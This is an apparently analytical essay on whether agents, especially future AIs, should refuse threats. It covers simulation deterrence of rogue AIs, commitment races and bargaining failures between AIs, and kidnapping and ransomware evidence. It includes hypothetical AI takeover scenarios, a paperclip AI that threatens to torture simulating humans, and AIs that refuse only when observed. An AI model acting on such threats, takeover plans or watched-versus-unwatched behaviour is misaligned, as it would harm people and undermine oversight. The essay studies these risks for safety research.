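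In 2024, while negotiating the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that an AI should be willing to accept the simulators' trades if the simulations were convincing. Soares had doubted this partly because simulators would have to guess, from an enormous number of possibilities, which AIs really get built. Matolcsi answered that they could wait until an alien species in their region of space was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that one. The concession covers offers, and Soares didn't withdraw the claim that an AI would ignore a threat.

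### What a weak threat could buy

An AI could also make small concessions rather than obey fully or refuse completely. One commenter in the 2010 thread argued that the AI would give up control in proportion to how much the simulated consequences mattered to it. The commenter thought it would not give up much, "but some", because the threat is improbable.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is a copy whose simulators will shut it down if it misbehaves. It won't give up half the universe to avoid this, but it should give up anything worth less than about 0.1% of what it expects to achieve. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce what it achieves by at most one part in a hundred million. If sparing the Earth requires no more than that, an AI that decides case by case would accept the loss even if it thought punishment very unlikely, but an AI with a firm policy of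 refusing threats would not.

A commenter who joined the discussion in 2025 thought Soares's argument was invalid but still expected the scheme to fail. Treating humans kindly would require an AI to keep the Earth habitable, which restricts how it can use energy and matter. The commenter expected these extra constraints to outweigh the benefits of the deal very quickly. An AI could then reject the humans' terms for that reason alone, whatever it thought about threats.

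## Where refusal fails, and what happens when real threats are refused

A refusal policy protects an agent only from threateners who would change their plans because of it. Suppose a share *s* of threateners are unresponsive, meaning they threaten everyone and punish anyone who refuses, while the rest threaten only targets that will give in. An agent that always gives in loses *R* each time it meets a threatener. An agent that always refuses loses *T* when punished by an unresponsive threatener and nothing to the rest, for an average loss of *sT* per encounter. Refusing is therefore better only if *s* is less than *R*/*T*.

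If an agent loses 10 by conceding and 100 by being punished, it should refuse as long as fewer than 10% of threateners are unresponsive. This limit falls as the punishment gets worse. If the agent would lose 1,000,000 by being punished, it should refuse only if fewer than one in 100,000 threateners are unresponsive.

Some goals cap *T*. Nelson's rogue AI can't lose more than its calculation, so with the chances of success used earlier, its limit stays at about 9% however harsh the simulators are. *T* has no such cap for an AI that can suffer or that cares about suffering elsewhere.

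### Refusals that the threatener cannot see

Responsive threateners who mistake a refuser for a payer do the same damage as unresponsive ones. If they make this mistake with probability *e*, the refuser loses an average of (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*)*T* per encounter. If the limit is 10% and 4% of threateners are unresponsive, the rest can misjudge refusers about 6% of the time before paying becomes the better policy.

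Often a threatener can't tell which victims will refuse. Suppose it can't, and 75% of them will, which is below the 83% needed to make threats unprofitable in the threat game. With that game's payoffs, the threatener expects to gain 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 from each threat, so it threatens everyone and punishes the three quarters who refuse. One more refuser wouldn't change this. If the share of refusers rose to 90%, the threats would stop, and those who would give in would be safe because others had risked punishment by refusing.

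Victims also have trouble working out what has happened to them. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) points out that ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files until it pays, sometimes ruins them by accident because it has to encrypt them quickly. The victim usually finds out only after paying, and may reasonably conclude that the attackers broke their word. Victims can also mistake malice for punishment, because someone who wants to do harm anyway can first make an impossible demand and then blame the victim for refusing it. An agent that mistakes accidents and malice for punishment will overestimate how many threateners are stubborn and may start paying when it shouldn't, while one that explains away real punishments will underestimate the number.

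Victims' behavior can also change the share of unresponsive threateners. If victims give in once that share, *s*, passes *R*/*T*, threateners gain by making themselves unresponsive until *s* passes the limit. When the limit is one in 100,000, very few of them need to do so. Soares's answer to these imitators was to refuse even the genuine fanatics. This deters people who predict the victim's policy before deciding whether to become fanatics, but not a threatener that binds itself without considering that policy.

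### Agents with the same theory can still collide

Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AIs, thinks many people in AI safety overlook this last possibility. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that the usual reasons for believing this are too weak. One is that advanced AIs would adopt logical decision theory, or something close to it, and so would know how to deal with one another.

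DiGiovanni distinguishes prisoner's dilemmas from bargaining problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to trust each other. Programs that can read each other's code can establish that trust by each following the rule "cooperate if the other program is the same as mine". Even a causal decision theorist could adopt that rule. In a bargaining problem, each player wants a different settlement, and being cleverer or more trustworthy doesn't determine which settlement they reach. Threats are bargaining problems because the threatener would most like the victim to concede, the victim would most like the threatener to drop the threat, and both prefer either outcome to a punishment that hurts them both.

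A popular solution is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and says it solves the problem only if the other side adopts the same policy or adapts to it. An agent can't count on its opponent adopting the same policy. Two agents might both accept logical decision theory as an ideal and still start with different beliefs, attend to different evidence and calculate with different shortcuts, so that one agent's choice doesn't determine the other's. They may also have to bargain before either has become very capable. Nor can an agent count on its opponent adapting. An agent that commits to the Fair Policy deliberately stops adapting to its opponent to avoid exploitation, and its opponent may have done the same.

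Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. An updateless agent ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including what the other side has demanded. Two such agents are in effect playing chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

In the threat game, refusal can fail even when both sides choose well given their beliefs, because those beliefs may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a threatener believes that 70% of victims refuse. Committing to punish has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, or 1.6, so it commits. The victim believes that only 10% of threats are real. It expects to lose 5 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it refuses. The threatener ends up with −2 and the victim with −50.

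Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when players disagree about what is fair. Each player starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 each, and if the other disagrees, offers a series of worse ones: 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The players should eventually agree on an outcome better than a fight. The proposer loses more at each step than the other player does, so nobody gains by starting from a greedy idea of fairness. DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both players have agreed to use it, but imagines an AI called Clippy that opts out. Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down in a straight confrontation, and fears that the procedure would embolden Friendly by making disagreement less dangerous. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but to believe that promise, Clippy would have to verify what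 Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

One reader thought the essay inconsistent. DiGiovanni says that causal agents aren't at a disadvantage, because they can commit to doing whatever it would be good to have committed to, but the reader objected that if all agents did this, they would have no bargaining problems left. DiGiovanni answered that such a commitment helps when other agents can see it and respond, but doesn't coordinate two agents who can't see each other's commitments. The same reader suggested that an agent might examine its opponent's code, find that it rejects greedy demands, and moderate its own. DiGiovanni replied that the same argument could favor greedy demands, since an agent committed to one hopes its opponent will examine *its* code and moderate. Another reader asked why humans should work on any of this when future AIs will be better at it.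 DiGiovanni's main reply was that early ones might not be, and might also inherit bad commitments from the people who built them.

DiGiovanni has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A threatener who knows that an agent follows logical decision theory can infer that the agent will refuse when refusing prevents threats, but neither party can infer from this whether the other is still paying attention. The argument doesn't show that collisions would be common, though. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of opponents and therefore safer.

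### A kidnapper who might kill in anger

A threatener can be dangerous without a firm commitment if there is a modest chance that they will act irrationally, as the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1976 with a model of a kidnapping. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends the game. A kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if they do, demands a ransom *D*. The family offers an amount *C*, from zero to *D*. The kidnapper then either accepts *C* and frees the hostage or kills the hostage. In both cases, the police catch the kidnapper with probability *q*.

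A kidnapper who thinks clearly never kills in Selten's version. Killing brings in no money, and the penalty for a captured murderer is at least as bad as the penalty for one who released the hostage. But Selten assumed that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing anyway, with probability

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. An offer of nothing leads to a killing with probability *a*, an offer of half the demand with probability *a*/2, and full payment never does.

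Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies. The family does best to pay in full as long as the demand is no more than

*aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)).

If the demand is higher than this, the family should offer less than the kidnapper asks, and if it exceeds *aW* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)), the family should offer nothing. The kidnapper's best demand is the largest one that the family will meet in full.

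If *a* is 0.25, *q* is 0.2 and *W* is 80, the family pays any demand up to 20 in full. It offers 12.5 if the kidnapper demands 25, and nothing if the demand is above about 33. So the kidnapper asks for 20, the family pays, and the hostage goes free. If being caught after a release is as bad for the kidnapper as losing 50, the kidnapper gains 6 on average from the crime.

Nobody dies when both sides play this way, but the crime is profitable only because the kidnapper might kill the hostage pointlessly. If *a* were below about 14%, the same kidnapper would expect to lose and would not take a hostage. If *a* were 0.5, the ransom would rise from 20 to about 33. A kidnapper who could choose a temperament would therefore choose a violent one, up to a point. This matches Ellsberg's advice to threateners.

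A family that will pay nothing, whatever the demand, is safe if the kidnapper knows this beforehand, because he would risk capture for no ransom. If he doesn't know, the family loses 20 on average by refusing. Its average loss from paying is 16, since the police recover the ransom one time in five. The policy protects the family only by deterring the kidnapper, so a family that keeps it secret takes on the risk of refusing without any benefit.

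If better policing caught half of all kidnappers, the ransom would rise to 32, because the family would be more willing to hand over money it expected to get back. The kidnapper would still be worse off, with an expected loss of 9. Iqbal and colleagues extend the model by letting the chance of capture depend on what happens to the hostage. If the police catch kidnappers who release their hostages more often than those who kill them, killing can become the rational choice, and the threat no longer depends on anger.

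Ryan and colleagues adapt the game to ransomware, where an angry attacker abandons the negotiation and the victim loses its data. They set the probability of this at 1 − (*C*/*D*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* now measures aggression and can be any positive number. If the victim offers half the demand, the attacker ends the talks half the time when *a* is 1 and three quarters of the time when *a* is 2. An offer of nothing always ends the talks. They reason that a kidnapper may be reluctant to kill even when ignored, while an attacker far from the victim has no such reluctance. Rejecting a low offer also maintains the attacker's reputation with future victims. Their attacker has to guess what the data is worth, and may mistakenly demand more than the victim would ever pay.

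### Kidnappings and the policy of no concessions

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, and Britain has a similar policy. Many other Western governments reportedly pay ransoms. This difference makes kidnapping the best-known natural test of refusal, although two reviews of the evidence reach different conclusions.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they concede, using a statistical model that estimates when the underlying rate of a rare event has changed. Kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. Killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and Brandt and colleagues attribute this to the dominance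 of religious fundamentalist groups.

In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) examined this study and earlier work and found little sign that the policy deters kidnappers. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans whom terrorists and other groups kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, along with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims. The two countries that most clearly refuse to pay therefore head the list. This proves little, since there may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, or they may be more hated there. But two other studies, including one of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America, also found no clear link between a government's policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens.

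Jenkins gives three reasons why the policy might not deter kidnappers, and they correspond closely to the weak points in the theory. Kidnappers may not know about the policy. They may not believe it, and the Reagan administration gave them grounds for doubt when it secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because a group that wants publicity, recruits or a human shield gets these whether or not anyone pays. Some groups make demands they know a government will reject so that they can blame it for the killing, and refusal can't deter a group that gains by punishing.

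The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. A gang that seizes whichever foreigner it finds ignores the policy of the victim's government, so no government's policy protects its own citizens, but the gang may still kidnap more often when ransoms are high. In Brazil, the government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the next year, and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. In Argentina, the government refused, and the guerrillas turned to foreign companies, whose payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Uruguay, the government also refused, but kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it, and that catching the kidnappers matters more than either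 policy.

Both bodies of evidence also lack a sharp contrast between paying and refusing. According to Jenkins, Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving American hostages in 2001–2013 and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the countries most inclined to pay. Nobody has observed a country that always pays or one that always refuses.

The harm from refusing to pay ransoms is easier to see. According to a 2015 West Point study cited by Jenkins, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. As a crude estimate, suppose policy explained the whole difference and paying led to 87% more kidnappings, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates. For every 100 hostages taken under a policy of refusal, 47 would die. Under a policy of paying, there would be 187 hostages, of whom about 22 would die.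 At these death rates, refusal would save lives only if paying nearly quadrupled the number of kidnappings. This calculation leaves out the attacks that ransoms fund. It also treats the difference in death rates as entirely due to policy, though Jenkins attributes the American deaths partly to jihadists' particular hatred of the United States. Even so, it resembles the *R*/*T* limit in that, when the punishment is death, deterring some threateners may not make up for the harm the rest do.

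### Ransomware: more refusals and more attacks

Ransomware gangs mostly want money, so refusal ought to deter them more than it deters terrorists. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that only 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). The rate was 63% in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*). Payments in 2025 totaled about $820 million, a figure Chainalysis expects to rise as it identifies more of them.

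The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in the same year. Some of this rise may not be real, since the count relies on the gangs' own claims, and false claims would also lower the apparent share of victims who pay. The sudden drop in that share also appears in only one set of figures. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond, had already put it at 28% in early 2024 and found 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). Most victims now refuse in both sets of figures, but there is no sign in either that attackers have given up.

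The costs of an attack help to explain why. The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025, as gangs concentrated on larger victims. At a payment rate of 28%, an attack would bring in nearly $16,700 on average. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks sell access to a victim for an average of $439. If that were an attacker's only expense, attacks would be profitable as long as 1% of victims paid. Even if only one purchase in ten led to a ransom demand, attackers would break even when about 7% of victims paid. Attackers have other expenses, and the median payment is a poor guide to average income. But with attempts this cheap, a refusal rate of 72% is far too low to deter attackers.

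Refusing may cost an individual victim less than it does in the threat game, where paying removes all the harm. In a 2023 industry survey cited in the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025), businesses that paid lost an average of $5.06 million, not counting the ransom, and those that refused lost $5.17 million. On those averages, paying saved money only if the ransom was below $110,000. But the businesses that paid may have been the ones with most to lose, so the survey can't show what would have happened had they refused. Criminals also often fail to delete stolen data as agreed, and several experts told The Record that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

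On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* calls the ban the first of its kind, but StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat* reports that North Carolina and Florida had barred their public bodies from paying by July 2022. A hospital covered by such a ban doesn't have to convince attackers that it will refuse, because paying would be illegal.

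Britain's partial ban on ransom payments will be a credible commitment, but attackers also have to know about it, and specialists doubt that they will notice. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025) that most cybercriminals "are not discerning" and that it would probably take a full ban to get their attention. Some participants in a workshop at the institute made the same point and added that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Gangs that do notice may turn to British companies outside the ban, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to corporations.

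### People and language models under pressure

Laboratory games remove some of these complications. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. People often give up a very small share to punish a greedy demand, even when they will never meet the proposer again.

Extortion can also happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that let one player fix the relationship between both players' winnings. An extortioner can, for example, ensure that its gain above the payoff for mutual defection is three times the other player's. The other player earns the most by cooperating fully, but this increases the extortioner's winnings even more. Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this in 2014 by matching people with computer programs that were either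 extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs beat every human opponent but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing lowered people's own winnings but lowered the extortionate programs' winnings by more.

Those programs were unresponsive threateners. They followed a fixed rule, so defiance could not improve their behaviour, and the players would have earned more by giving in. The players may have hoped to teach their opponent a lesson, or they may have disliked unfairness. Either way, the experiment supports the idea that pride can make an agent refuse without any special decision theory.

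Evidence about language models is much thinner. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested a popular belief that models perform better when threatened. They added threats to difficult exam questions in some runs and offers of a tip in others, and neither generally made a significant difference to the scores. This is weak evidence about blackmail, because the models were already supposed to answer correctly, so they had nothing to concede, and they had no reason to think the user could carry out the threat. Experiments with surrogate goals, which are decoys meant to draw threats away from what an agent really values, are more relevant but don't measure refusal. A proper test would give a model a goal to pursue, have a believable threatener make a demand that conflicted with that goal, and vary how well the threatener could predict the model's answer.

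DiGiovanni's essay suggests a reason to test hidden and visible refusals separately. Training might reward an AI for refusing when others can see the refusal and adjust their behaviour, but that gives it no reason to refuse when nobody can see and refusing only makes it worse off. DiGiovanni also cites work showing that some common training methods can converge only on behaviour that causal decision theory recommends. An AI with a good record of refusing blackmailers could therefore still give in to one who had never heard of it.

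### From repeated threats to a single one

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs see how often people pay and come back or move on accordingly, so refusing to pay can discourage later threats. This ordinary reason for refusing doesn't apply in simulation deterrence, where the two sides never meet and the rogue AI has no record to consult and no later encounters in which a reputation would help it. The remaining argument for refusing is that a threatener who can predict refusal has less reason to make the threat. Data on kidnapping and ransomware don't test this argument, because those criminals can't predict a victim's response by reading its source code.

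In one respect, an AI refusing simulators is better placed than a person refusing a gang. Refusal often fails in practice because attackers take whoever is available and know little about them. Simulators would choose the AI deliberately and study it in detail before deciding whether to threaten it. If they care only about results, they are much less likely than a gang to punish a refuser by mistake. They would also get none of the side benefits that make terrorists indifferent to ransom, unless they wanted revenge or to impress someone in their own world.

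The AI can't learn from experience how many simulators would want revenge. Even if all 356 kidnappings in the Maryland database had been the work of responsive kidnappers, that would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that no more than about 0.8% of kidnappers are unresponsive. That would justify refusing a threat whose punishment was 100 times as bad as the demand. For a punishment 100,000 times as bad, the AI would need about 300,000 cases without an unresponsive threatener, all involving threateners like the one it faced.

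## Commitment races: the incentive to bind oneself first

Refusing a threat goes badly if the threatener has already bound itself to punish anyone who refuses. Such a commitment may have been a good bet even if it fails, because an opponent who learned of it early enough would have given in. The same is true of a commitment to refuse. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself before it finds out what the other has done, and if both do so, the target may refuse and the threatener may carry out the punishment.

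Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He held the argument tentatively and wasn't sure it mattered much, but in a September 2020 note he ranked it among the most important things to think about.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. These agents ignore how their present options came about, so if someone has maliciously made giving in the option with the best expected consequences, they give in.

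Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they think might yield and won't retaliate. They also yield to credible threats themselves, unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. Concern for their reputation often stops them, but it may not when the stakes are very high or nobody else will find out.

When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. A potential victim can win the same way by committing to refuse before the threatener commits to anything.

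Which agent commits "first" depends on which one adapts to the other's commitment, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the other gradually, and at every point it adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far. An agent built a thousand years later can still come first if its opponent works out what it will do and adapts to that. This is why the commenters who discussed Nelson's promise in 2010 could disagree about whether the humans or the AI had moved first.

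An agent can also learn about its opponents just by thinking about them. If it reasons long enough about game theory, it may realise that some opponent is bound to make a harsh demand, and it will then want to give in. It may therefore prefer to commit before it has thought much. Abram Demski described the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic. They will try to strike a balance, but each gains by committing a little earlier than would be best for everyone. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Both do better if it lasts a long time, but each wants to be the one who ends it.

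### The price of racing in Chicken

These are the payoffs in one version of Chicken, with the row player's first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Suppose each driver can bind itself to dare before seeing whether the other has done the same, and a driver who hasn't bound itself swerves. Swerving is the best response to a driver who is sure to dare. If neither driver is bound, each would be tempted to dare, but in this example they both swerve anyway.

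Let *b* be the probability that the other driver binds itself. A driver who binds itself gets −9 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 14*b*. A driver who stays unbound gets 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2*b*. Binding is better when

5 − 14*b* > 3 − 2*b*,

which means *b* is below 1/6.

In equilibrium, exactly one driver in six binds itself. If fewer do, others gain by joining in, and if more do, some would gain by stopping. Both drivers then bind themselves in one case out of 36, and each expects about 2.67, a ninth less than the 3 it would get if neither ever did.

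A worse crash makes this equilibrium safer. If each driver gets −99 from a crash instead of −9, binding is worthwhile only when *b* is below 1/51. Both drivers then bind themselves in one case out of 2,601, and each expects 2.96. But this safety depends on the drivers knowing how often others bind themselves. Suppose that, in the original game, each driver wrongly believes that the other binds itself 10% of the time. Each then expects 3.6 from binding and 2.8 from staying unbound, so both bind themselves and get −9 every time they play. Such mistakes are most likely when agents commit early, before they know much about each other.

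Knowledge can also be a disadvantage in this example. Suppose one driver secretly looks before deciding, while its opponent still binds itself one time in six. The driver swerves if its opponent has committed and binds itself if not, so it expects about 4.33, compared with 2.67 without looking. But if the opponent knows that this driver will look first, it will certainly bind itself and get 5, while the driver who looked gets 1. Looking helps only if the opponent doesn't know about it, and an opponent that can simulate the driver would know.

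### How two fair-minded agents could go to war

Agents can end up in conflict even if they bind themselves only in self-defence. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

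Both solutions are reasonable ways to define fairness. The Nash solution chooses the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of matter, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use only 50 units, and the second can use all 100. The product is largest when each gets 50, so the Nash solution gives the first AI everything it can use. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each AI gets two-thirds of its maximum, which is 33.3 units for the first and 66.7 for the second.

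If each AI has adopted the solution that suits it better, together they claim 116.7 units. The first considers any demand above 50 to be bullying, and the second any demand above 33.3. Neither has tried to exploit the other, but they will fight if they have committed to punishing bullies whatever the consequences.

Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo considers whether AIs would be different. He thinks they could commit much more firmly than people, because they could alter their own code. Other agents might find it easier to verify these commitments, and harder to retaliate against an AI that bullies them. An AI might also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among other powerful agents. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly that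 could have gone if she had been able to commit to anything she liked.

### How simulation deterrence could start a race

Simulation deterrence gives both humans and AIs a reason to bind themselves. A race between them could proceed like this:

| Step | Commitment | What happens to the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans promise to punish any copy that attacks, as long as punishment could have influenced it. | If the AI gives in, its copies don't attack and humans have nobody to punish. |
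| 2 | The AI binds itself to ignore such promises. | The copies attack. Humans see that they can't influence them and have no reason to punish them. |
| 3 | Humans bind themselves to punish attackers even if the attackers had bound themselves to ignore threats. | If the AI had bound itself without taking this into account, its copies attack and humans punish them. |
| 4 | Other civilisations and AIs make similar commitments. | Punishments follow wherever a party bound to punish meets one bound to refuse. |

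The humans first carry out the punishment at step 3, because neither side can back down at that point. If their original promise had no exception for copies they can't influence, that promise would already be the commitment in step 3, and they would carry out the punishment as soon as the AI bound itself to ignore them. With the payoffs from the earlier threat game, each punished copy would lose 50 and the humans would lose 2. The humans would gain nothing, since the real AI they hoped to deter would have attacked in its own future anyway.

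From their point of view, humans have a reason to take step 3, because an AI that foresees it before binding itself may decide to comply after all. With each escalation, one side tries to put its commitment ahead of the other's last one in the order that matters, and neither side can be sure it has succeeded. An AI might respond to the prospect of step 3 by binding itself even earlier, before considering what humans might do.

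Nelson's Open Promise would probably stop this sequence early, because it is conditional on improving humanity's prospects, and a promise that every rogue AI ignored would not improve them. A harsher promise without that condition would have no natural stopping point.

Many people doubt that humans could bind themselves strongly enough to reach step 3, but humans might delegate the commitment to a machine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a threat may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people an incentive to delegate it to AI agents. Nobody could then stop a threat from being carried out if it was made by mistake or triggered by a false alarm. A successful humanity that irrevocably instructed an AI to punish copies would also be unable to stop the punishment if it changed its mind.

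The AI in the simulation could also make threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, describes a scenario in which a prosperous civilisation in 2050 simulates what would have happened if things had gone differently. In half of the simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips takes over. It knows that some civilisations will simulate it, so it tells them that one day it will simulate *them*, and will torture them if they don't make enough paperclips. Shutting down the simulation doesn't help, because the AI may be real somewhere else. The people check its code, find that it will keep its word, and start making paperclips.

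This reverses Nelson's scheme. Humans who run copies of hostile AIs to threaten them may learn of threats that those AIs have made against humans, and a threat works on agents that give in only if they know about it. The post recommends that, before simulating anything, humans bind themselves never to concede. It also recommends that they commit to doing half as much harm in return for any harm they suffer. The first commitment is defensive, but the second adds another punishment that someone may have to carry out.

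### Whether capable agents would avoid the trap

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. In reply to Kokotajlo, he illustrated what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy with an example in which someone demands $6 out of $10 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing if he refuses. He thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5, no matter when they committed to demanding $6.

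This rule also works well when people disagree slightly about what is fair. If two people who follow it each think they deserve $5.50, and one demands that amount, the other accepts almost 82% of the time. That is much better than the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs. But DiGiovanni's objection about opponents who don't adapt still applies. Yudkowsky would accept a committed demand for $9 slightly less than five times in nine, and the rest of the time both would get nothing.

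Another participant pointed out that an opponent could use the same idea against Yudkowsky, punishing him in proportion to how far his notion of fairness was from the opponent's own. He would then have an incentive to change his notion of fairness, just as his rule gives greedy people an incentive to change their demands. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, and that he would refuse to be exploited by an agent that did. The participant replied that Yudkowsky would lose money too, and asked why anyone should expect most superintelligences to share his intuitions.

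Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about ideally rational agents. By Kokotajlo's narrow definition, an agent that turns down money to avoid rewarding greed doesn't choose by consequences alone. But he worried about the AIs that people will actually build. Someone might design an AI around a textbook theory of rationality, or the AI might pick one up while it was still "young" and "dumb". Reasoning only from consequences works well for an agent acting alone, so training might not correct it. By the time the AI could adopt a better theory, it might already be in a commitment race.

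Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and said that everyone else seemed to have got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. Dai thought it was also plausible that agents would race as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky then conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue. He had been describing properties that a solution ought to have, and had not derived one from first principles.

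Kokotajlo went further in his reply to Dai, saying he suspects that no simple algorithm in the same family as causal, evidential and updateless decision theory works well when many different agents can learn about one another and modify themselves. He thinks the best 10% of humans might outperform all such algorithms, and perhaps even the best 90% would. He hopes he is wrong. In the meantime, he suggests looking at less tidy methods, such as giving an agent a strong aversion to anything it recognises as exploitation, or having it avoid thinking in detail about possible adversaries until it understands commitment races better.

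Kokotajlo acknowledged that an aversion to exploitation doesn't protect an agent from threateners who don't respond to it. But he expects advanced AIs to cooperate at least as well as people do, and thinks that even AIs that were only as good at cooperating as people would most likely squabble for a while and then set up a stable government.

Dai was less reassured by the comparison with people, because people often give in to threats, including empty threats of hell. An AI that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better at resisting. Future threats may also be unlike anything in human history. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content if they want them to work, but an acausal threatener could demand that its victims build an AI that serves the threatener and let that AI take over.

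The two sides disagree less than their starting positions suggest. Yudkowsky admits that he has no general solution, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect disaster by default. They still disagree about how likely real AIs are to become good at handling these situations before they bind themselves to anything dangerous. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence that would settle this.

### Soto: the problem moves into the prior

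An agent that follows updateless decision theory does whatever it would have been best to commit to, so it doesn't have to hurry to commit in advance. Martín Soto, who worked on the theory with Demski, argues that this only moves the problem of commitment races into the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

In Chicken, an updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior estimate of how often other drivers bind themselves. If that estimate is 10%, the best policy is to dare, whatever the agent later learns about its opponent, but if it is 25%, the best policy is to stay unbound. Two updateless agents that both start from 10% will crash even though they follow the theory, because their prior is wrong and neither uses what it learns about the other to avoid the crash.

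Soto thinks this reflects a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can avoid a crash, but others can then influence it through what they do. Ignoring that information makes the agent harder to manipulate, but may leave it committed to a policy that turns out to be terrible. The agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision either depends on the facts, in which case others can exploit it, or doesn't, in which case the agent isn't really using them.

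A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested a defence that has the same trade-off. A driver could wear a blindfold, so that the opponent gains nothing by removing its own steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since the driver must then act on what it believed before putting the blindfold on.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything it likes and react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as "scared" of information. But the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect its later actions, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

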